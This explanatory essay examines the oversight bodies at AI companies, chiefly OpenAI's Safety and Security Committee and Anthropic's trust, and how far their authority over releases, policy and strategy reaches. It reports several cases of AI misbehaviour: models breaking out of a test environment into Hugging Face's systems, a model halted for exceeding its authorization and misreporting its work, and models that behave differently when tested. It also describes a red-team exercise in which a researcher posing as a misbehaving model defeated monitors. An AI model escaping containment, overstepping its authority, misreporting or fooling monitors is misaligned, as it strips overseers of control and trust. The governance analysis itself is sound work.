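# How far the authority of independent oversight boards in AI companies should reach: single decisions, policy and strategy

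## The oversight bodies and the decisions AI companies make

An oversight body in an AI company is a committee, board or trust that checks the company's management and has some independence from it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a model. The committee belongs to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which also appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that rules on whether particular posts stay up. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their designs because they thought the profit motive was a poor guard against the risks of AI and wanted boards that shareholders could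 not easily pressure.

An independent oversight body may have authority over single decisions, such as whether a finished model may go on sale. Its authority may also extend to the standing rules behind many such decisions, or to the direction of the company. People disagree about how far it should extend, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing who already holds which powers.

### The board of directors and its duties

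Shareholders of an ordinary company elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their boards' duties. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, counts long-term plans, strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Because strategy is legally the board's responsibility, an outside body that wants to influence it has to go through the board or choose who sits on it.

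Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. They may not let the company break the law for profit, and they must make an honest effort to see that it has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves by reading the material information, questioning what management presents and taking reasonable time to consider it.

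Delaware courts defer to directors when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision proves unwise. Directors usually breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. A board that studied the test results, asked hard questions and then approved a model that did great damage would have a strong defense if shareholders sued.

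Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider everyone else's interests only as a means to that end. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery restated this rule. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, identifies its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

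In the July case, MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25% of its common stock to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available to stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, and dismissed the stockholders' suit.

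The public benefit corporation form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does much less to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the duty to balance interests by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders may sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue the directors on this ground. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt such a law can hold directors to account. It also reports the view that the law is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who choose to weigh the public's interests.

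OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security issues, and may consider only the company's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes this duty among the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring that October.

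### Overseers, safety staff and regulators

An oversight body has a limited remit and does not run the company. It has no sales targets to meet, and its members do not report to the chief executive. But its members may also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors of the foundation, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, and many of the foundation's directors are also on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring.

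Management's own safety staff can look like an independent oversight body from outside. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The group sends recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may act without the group's participation. The company's board can reverse that decision or order a different course. The advisers may well know more about the model than anyone on the board, but they hold their positions at the discretion of the people whose plans they review.

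A regulator takes its power from statute, so the company cannot abolish it or rewrite its remit. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that violations could bring penalties of millions of dollars. The state can punish violations after the fact, but the law does not require developers to get permission before a launch. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described the law's requirements to Fortune as a low floor, because each developer picks its own plan. A company's internal rules can be stricter. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

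An oversight body gets its legal force from a document, and the type of document matters. A Delaware board may delegate much of its own authority to a committee of its directors. A company's charter may also give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic used this option for its trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust to hold. Separate organizations can use a contract, and OpenAI's committee needs one because it is a committee of the foundation, not of the company whose models it reviews.

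### Case decisions, policy and strategy

One OpenAI model, Astra, raised decisions at every level within a few weeks of 2026.

A case decision settles a single matter, such as whether to release Astra to users and with which protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step, so it needed stronger safeguards. Whoever makes such a decision needs detailed facts about one model, usually quickly.

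The Critical level is a policy, a standing rule that governs many later decisions. It comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. The framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. Raising either threshold slightly would exempt a series of future models from the extra safeguards without anyone having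 made a decision about any one of them.

Strategy is the choice of the company's goals, pace, spending and lines of research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had slowed the growth of its training, which is a strategic decision. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company also estimated that its new monitoring added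 roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The three levels overlap. An instruction to halt development at a threshold is formally a policy, but obeying it changes the company's pace of research, which is part of its strategy. A committee that repeatedly held back flagship models would also shape strategy, even though it was never given authority over it.

### The kinds of power

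The weakest power an oversight body can have is a right to information. The chair of OpenAI's committee may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives what the directors receive, plus anything else the board is given on AI safety and security. Information alone doesn't let an oversight body stop a decision, but every stronger power depends on it.

A company may ignore advice without responding. Anthropic says its trust advises the board and leadership on how to maximize the benefits of advanced AI and mitigate its risks. A recommendation is harder to ignore if the company has to respond to it. Meta's Oversight Board can propose changes to Meta's content rules. Meta may refuse, but it has to answer in public, so outsiders can judge its reasons.

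A veto is the power to stop a decision without the power to choose what happens instead. When an overworked or poorly informed committee fails to act, a launch goes ahead if the overseers have to object to stop it, but is held up if it needs their approval. OpenAI's arrangement has elements of both systems. OpenAI (2025) described a committee with the authority to delay a release until it had resolved its safety concerns, while the California memorandum provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee may also require particular safeguards, even for a model that the company could release under its own thresholds, which goes somewhat beyond a veto because the committee then chooses part of the remedy.

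Deciding means choosing the outcome. Meta's Oversight Board does this when it orders Meta to restore a post or take it down. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the initial decision on model releases.

The power to appoint and remove directors affects these decisions indirectly. A body with this power picks the directors, who pick the chief executive, who decides about models. The body itself may never see a test result. Directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever chose them, so the body cannot simply give them orders. It can replace them, but how strong a threat this is depends on how ready the body is to act.

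### The main bodies compared

The level of decision an oversight body deals with doesn't determine how much power it has. A body can veto decisions in individual cases but only advise on strategy, or it can choose the people who set strategy but have no say over any single release.

| Body | Level of decision | Power | Who appoints the members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Cases; safety and security practices more widely | Can require safeguards or halt a release; approval right over the company's safety and security actions | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its own directors |
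| OpenAI Foundation | Strategy, through the directors; a few basic rules of the company | Appoints and removes the company's directors; veto over changes to the mission or governance guidelines and over sales of material assets | The foundation's own board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly strategy, through the directors | Elects and removes a majority of directors; advises the board and leadership | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees; trustees now elect one another |
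| Meta's Oversight Board | Cases; policy | Decides cases; makes policy recommendations that Meta must answer | Trustees whom Meta appoints, on proposals from the board's own membership committee |

None of the four can set strategy directly, but the foundation and the trust come closest. The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. They choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's founders control the choice of the other three because they hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

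Some of the table's entries are less certain than they look. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", the phrase that sets the limits of the committee's approval right, so a decision to begin a very large training run might or might not fall within it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, could not find a clear statement in Anthropic's prospectus of who has the last word on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for that decision to go to the board. Anthropic's trust has no published right to hold back a model, which OpenAI's committee can do. The trust can, however, replace most of Anthropic's board, while the committee cannot appoint or dismiss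 any of OpenAI's directors.

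## Reviewing a model release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee acts late in the review of a new model. By then, staff have tested the model, an internal group has judged the results, and the chief executive or a delegate has made a launch decision or is about to. The Preparedness Framework sets out these earlier steps. The version in force dates from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

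### From test results to a launch decision

OpenAI's framework requires a review of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a danger threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risk. Every frontier model meant for outside users gets a review. An agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) also gets one if it is a large enough advance, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A big change to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, can require another review. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that settles doubtful cases and can therefore decide that a model needs no review.

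Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers try to measure the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model, so they run a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. The tests for biological weapons cover the work from the first idea to the release of the agent, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures and ordering materials online. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

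Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which considers both the test scores and how reliable the tests are. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or that it has not and needs no further action. It may also ask for a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

Once a model crosses the High threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Severe harm here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting it to trusted customers. A model that is High in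 cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It is instructed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

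The framework lets the Safety and Security Committee observe this process and gives it the right to review decisions and demand reports from management. The power to reverse a decision rests with "the Board". OpenAI wrote that text six months before its restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that the text omits the committee's current power to halt a release.

All of this depends on the people who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

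### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as its first members: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role could draw scrutiny, since he would be advising the board on the safety of his own launches. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

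Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15. The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an early reasoning model, and OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on later models and on monitoring after release. By February 2025, OpenAI was saying that the committee oversaw major releases and could delay them.

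The California Attorney General's memorandum of October 2025 turned these internal arrangements into commitments to the state. The committee keeps its authority under the 2024 consent, including oversight of safety and security "processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. The Attorney General must promptly receive a copy of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The mission-only rule for safety and security issues also applies to members acting for the committee.

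The committee's most specific power is to halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit, or to require safeguards for it. If a model scored below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend no further action, and the chief executive could approve the launch without breaking the framework. The committee could still stop the launch, for example, because the model misleads users about what it has done.

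The committee's power over training is less certain. It oversees development and arguably has the right to approve it, but releases are the only thing the memorandum expressly allows it to halt.

In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a Stanford Law School professor, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. He also found it unusual that a nonprofit with a minority stake would oversee the company.

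### Whether every release needs approval

According to some press accounts, the committee has the final say over releases. Stokel-Walker writes instead that Altman or a delegate decides and the committee can intervene. The documents give some support to both versions.

An approval right normally means that the company cannot act until the committee agrees. But OpenAI has not explained which "safety and security" actions this one covers, and the memorandum describes it as consistent with practice before the restructuring, which by OpenAI's account was to oversee major releases and delay them where necessary. OpenAI also did not change its decision procedure afterwards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published seven months after the memorandum to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. In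 that appendix, management makes the decisions and the committee "can review" them.

Kolter's court testimony suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before they launch, rather than only responding to problems. In May 2026 he testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, and mentioned requests for data that the committee had made "prior to final review", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

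The most likely reading is that major releases go to the committee in advance and that it can stop any of them, but that no published rule requires its consent for every launch. The contract, which OpenAI has not published, may contain such a rule. "Final say" is accurate in one respect, because the memorandum names nobody at the company who may overrule a halt. The foundation can change the committee's authority, but it must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change.

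### The members

Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, as the memorandum requires of the chair. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is a former OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He is also a non-voting observer of the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker. His appointment gave the foundation a second director from outside the company's board, which the Delaware Department of Justice had required it to have by late October.

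In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development, where necessary, among the steps developers could take by themselves. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

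Other members may be closer to the company. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone served on the committee in 2024. In September 2026 all three were still directors of the foundation and also sat on the company's board. If they remain on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

The same group found no public evidence that the foundation has any dedicated staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the personnel and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The foundation therefore has the means to get more help for the committee if the committee is short of it.

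### The delays Kolter described

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He said its questions and requests for more data had ended up causing a delay many other times. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is weak, partly because Kolter was describing his own committee's work. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, what worried the members or how many releases the committee let through. Two delays would suggest a strict committee if it had done five reviews, but a fairly permissive one if it had done fifty.

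The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee that can hold up a launch by asking for data seldom needs to veto one, and management can comply without admitting to a disagreement. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything very burdensome.

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI disputed the charge. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI was responsible for settling any unclear rules before the launch. The Safety and Security Committee oversees both launches and safety practices, so it could have ruled on what the rules meant in advance, but there is no public sign that anyone asked it to.

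### GPT-6 Astra and the rollout halted in September

GPT-6 Astra was a hard case because the framework's April 2025 text specified no safeguards for Critical models. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing such models until it has specified some. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they could meet a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, confirmed the Critical designation on September 1, and released Astra two days later.

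OpenAI justified going ahead by stating in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption, instead of drawing them from standards it already had. OpenAI could answer that it had specified safeguards before the release, as its framework requires, though in other documents. That answer is weaker for the weeks before the release, when some of Astra's training continued.

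The public record does not show who approved the launch. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. The committee could have halted the release and evidently did not. It may have voted in favor, set conditions or raised no objection.

OpenAI kept changing what it offered with Astra. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the published account of the model's tests and safeguards. The appendix described "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. Such an agent might differ enough from a chatbot to need a new review. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would decide whether it did if there were any doubt.

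OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model in late September over concerns about whether it stayed within the scope of its task and authorization, and whether it reported back accurately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, explained that staying in scope means doing only what the user has authorized. Accurate reporting, he said, means telling the user what the model really did, including anything it failed to complete. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined either term.

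These faults concern how a model behaves, while the framework's capability thresholds measure what it can do, so a model could stay below every threshold and still exceed its authorization. The committee has an express power to halt a release in that situation. Management could also have halted this one, since nothing in the framework obliges the chief executive to launch a model that passes. The public record does not show whether the committee or management made the decision. Barez welcomed the halt but wanted a way to determine how OpenAI had reached such decisions. He also called for independent oversight of these safety concerns, which is the job OpenAI has given the committee. Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but cautioned that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

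### Late cases and launch pressure

A review that centers on releases can miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, when there was no launch to approve. Not For Private Gain lists the decisions that preceded the break-in. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. These were safety decisions about model development, so they fell within the committee's remit, but it is not known whether the committee heard about any of them at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

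Christiano's main worry also concerns the period before a release. He fears that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could bring very rapid advances inside a company, and he cites OpenAI's prediction that such abilities might arrive within 18 months. A committee that waited for a product launch before reviewing a model could act too late.

OpenAI has started to move safety documentation earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, the company treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal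 deployment and external deployment. If the committee received documents from the stages before external deployment, it could review them before the company committed to a launch.

A formal finding can leave the committee little time before a launch. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical designation only two days before the model's launch, although the committee could have known of the possible danger almost four weeks before it.

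Stopping a model also becomes harder as its launch approaches. By then the company has paid for the training, and customers may be waiting. Committee members are not allowed to consider the cost to stockholders, but any who also sit on the company's board hear about that cost there. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that because so many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, will add to the pressure to release.

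Competition can even lower the standard a model has to meet. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own requirements. OpenAI must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The committee could still insist on the original safeguards, because its power to demand more does not depend on the company's thresholds.

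### Decisions without published reasons

For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. Neither the framework nor the memorandum requires the committee to publish anything about its own decisions.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of why a model is dangerous could help an attacker. But the committee could name the model, the length of the delay and the type of concern without revealing much. Outsiders currently cannot tell a delay over missing data from a delay over a dangerous model, or check whether members considered only the mission, as they are required to. The decisions also set no public precedent, so a later committee could approve a model with the same fault without outsiders noticing the change.

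Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed models, and to publish the 2024 consent that defines its authority. Aprill thinks it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law makes companies disclose so little.

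## What reaches the reviewers and what they are told

An oversight body can rule only on the matters that come before it. A referral trigger is the event or threshold that obliges a company to refer a matter to the body. A committee that first hears of a model when training begins will have much greater reach than one with the same veto that first hears of it at launch. Oversight bodies also need good information, because members who know only what management has told them will probably agree with management.

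### When a model reaches the reviewers

A review is easiest to enforce when a public launch triggers it. Outsiders can see the launch, so a company would struggle to hide a skipped review, and the reviewers have a finished model to test. But by then the company's own staff have usually been using the model for some time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues explained in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first.

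Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. A model with aims its developer never intended might start running without permission inside the company, or sabotage the training of its successor, long before any customer saw it. Testing the model alone also won't reveal dangers in the company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of the model. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

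A review triggered by a launch does not cover a model that is never launched. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If OpenAI kept its frontier models internal, the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases would not apply to them, even though staff might be using the company's most capable system every day. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models the company had in mid-July, already includes one, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic was using internally and had not released.

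A capability threshold solves that problem, since it applies to a model whether or not anyone plans to sell it. But the company itself usually measures the capability and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on the measurement. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with what it told an outside evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

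METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If a case goes to an oversight body only when a model crosses such a threshold, a small difference in the company's own very uncertain estimate determines whether the body hears about it. A safer rule would refer any model that the company cannot confidently place below the threshold. OpenAI applied similar caution to Astra in August. Even this rule would miss dangers that the threshold's drafters did not think to measure.

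Anthropic has a review process that comes before internal deployment, which is an earlier trigger than launch. Critics doubt how firmly the company has committed itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety. One is that Anthropic has written, alongside its main safety policy, a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

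Amodei has a point, at least about approvals. Internal use has no single start date because researchers constantly try out half-trained versions, and a committee of part-time directors could not approve each one. A workable trigger would have to be a larger step, such as the first time a model can change the company's own code without a person checking. Even that might come too late for an incident during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

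The start of training is the earliest of these points, and stopping there costs the least. But the model doesn't exist yet, so reviewers would have to judge a forecast based on smaller models and on the company's plans for containing the new one. They would also be ruling on much of the company's strategy. Even a sensible plan can produce a surprising model halfway through training, so a review at the start needs to be followed by further checks.

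Reviews can also follow a fixed schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies during a fixed period, regardless of what the companies were launching. A company cannot avoid a scheduled review by arguing that a model falls just below a threshold. But it can build and start using a much stronger model between two reviews, so scheduled reviews work best alongside reviews triggered by sudden changes.

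### The Deployment Safety Board and the disputes over GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had an early version of a capability trigger. Their joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed powerful models. According to Microsoft's policy statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, models that met the companies' capability thresholds had to go to the board before their first release or a later deployment. The board was a check on the teams launching products, but it was not independent, since both companies stood to profit from the launches.

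People at OpenAI disagreed about which releases of GPT-4, then its leading model, needed the joint board's approval and which had received it. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

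The directors heard about another case by chance, when an employee asked one of them after a meeting whether she knew about a safety breach in India. Microsoft had been testing an early GPT-4 there in its Bing search engine without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that its first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023, had gone through a safety review. It later acknowledged that some small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

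The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version that OpenAI released in November 2023, was about whether the model had to go to the joint board at all. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided it did not. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. In recorded testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, Murati said that Altman had told her a new model could skip the board on legal advice, and that this was untrue.

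In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said more generally that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. In reply, Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the directors' removal of Altman in November 2023 did not stem from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor's reply addresses why the directors acted and does not settle whether the joint board had approved the releases.

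Much of this evidence comes from people who had fallen out with Altman or left the company, but Microsoft's correction supports the account of the Indian tests. The three cases involved an added feature, a limited trial and a faster version, all of them short of a new flagship model. A company can most easily persuade itself that a trigger does not apply in cases like these. The directors might have learned of them sooner if someone had regularly sent them a list of the releases that management had decided not to refer, with the reason for each.

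### Who writes the briefing

Management's staff normally write the reviewers' briefing, as they do at OpenAI. The oversight committee there can demand more information, but it has to know what to ask for.

The organization of that staff work became the subject of a public dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. OpenAI told Constantin that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

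In both accounts, senior people handle separate subjects and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ over whether a team still exists. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI could answer that Jain has it. The practical question for the committee is who will notice a danger that spans several subjects. The attack on Hugging Face involved both hacking skill and a failure to keep agents contained, and separate reports on each might make the combination look less serious than it was.

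METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives some idea of what management's summaries can leave out. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

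The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict stayed the same, but an overseer with only the public text would have relied too much on this monitoring, one of the main safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

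Even the internal report was the company's own account. A METR researcher had earlier got closer to the evidence by spending several weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the software that monitors its AI agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. A committee needs to know both that the monitors can be beaten and that current models would struggle to do so, and it could not have learned either from a list of the monitors Anthropic had installed.

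An oversight body without technical staff can order this kind of work from others. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's trust can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so. The trustees may have been satisfied with what they had. But a right to open an inquiry helps only if someone notices a reason to use it, which is hard for part-time members without their own analysts.

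### Outside assessors inside the companies

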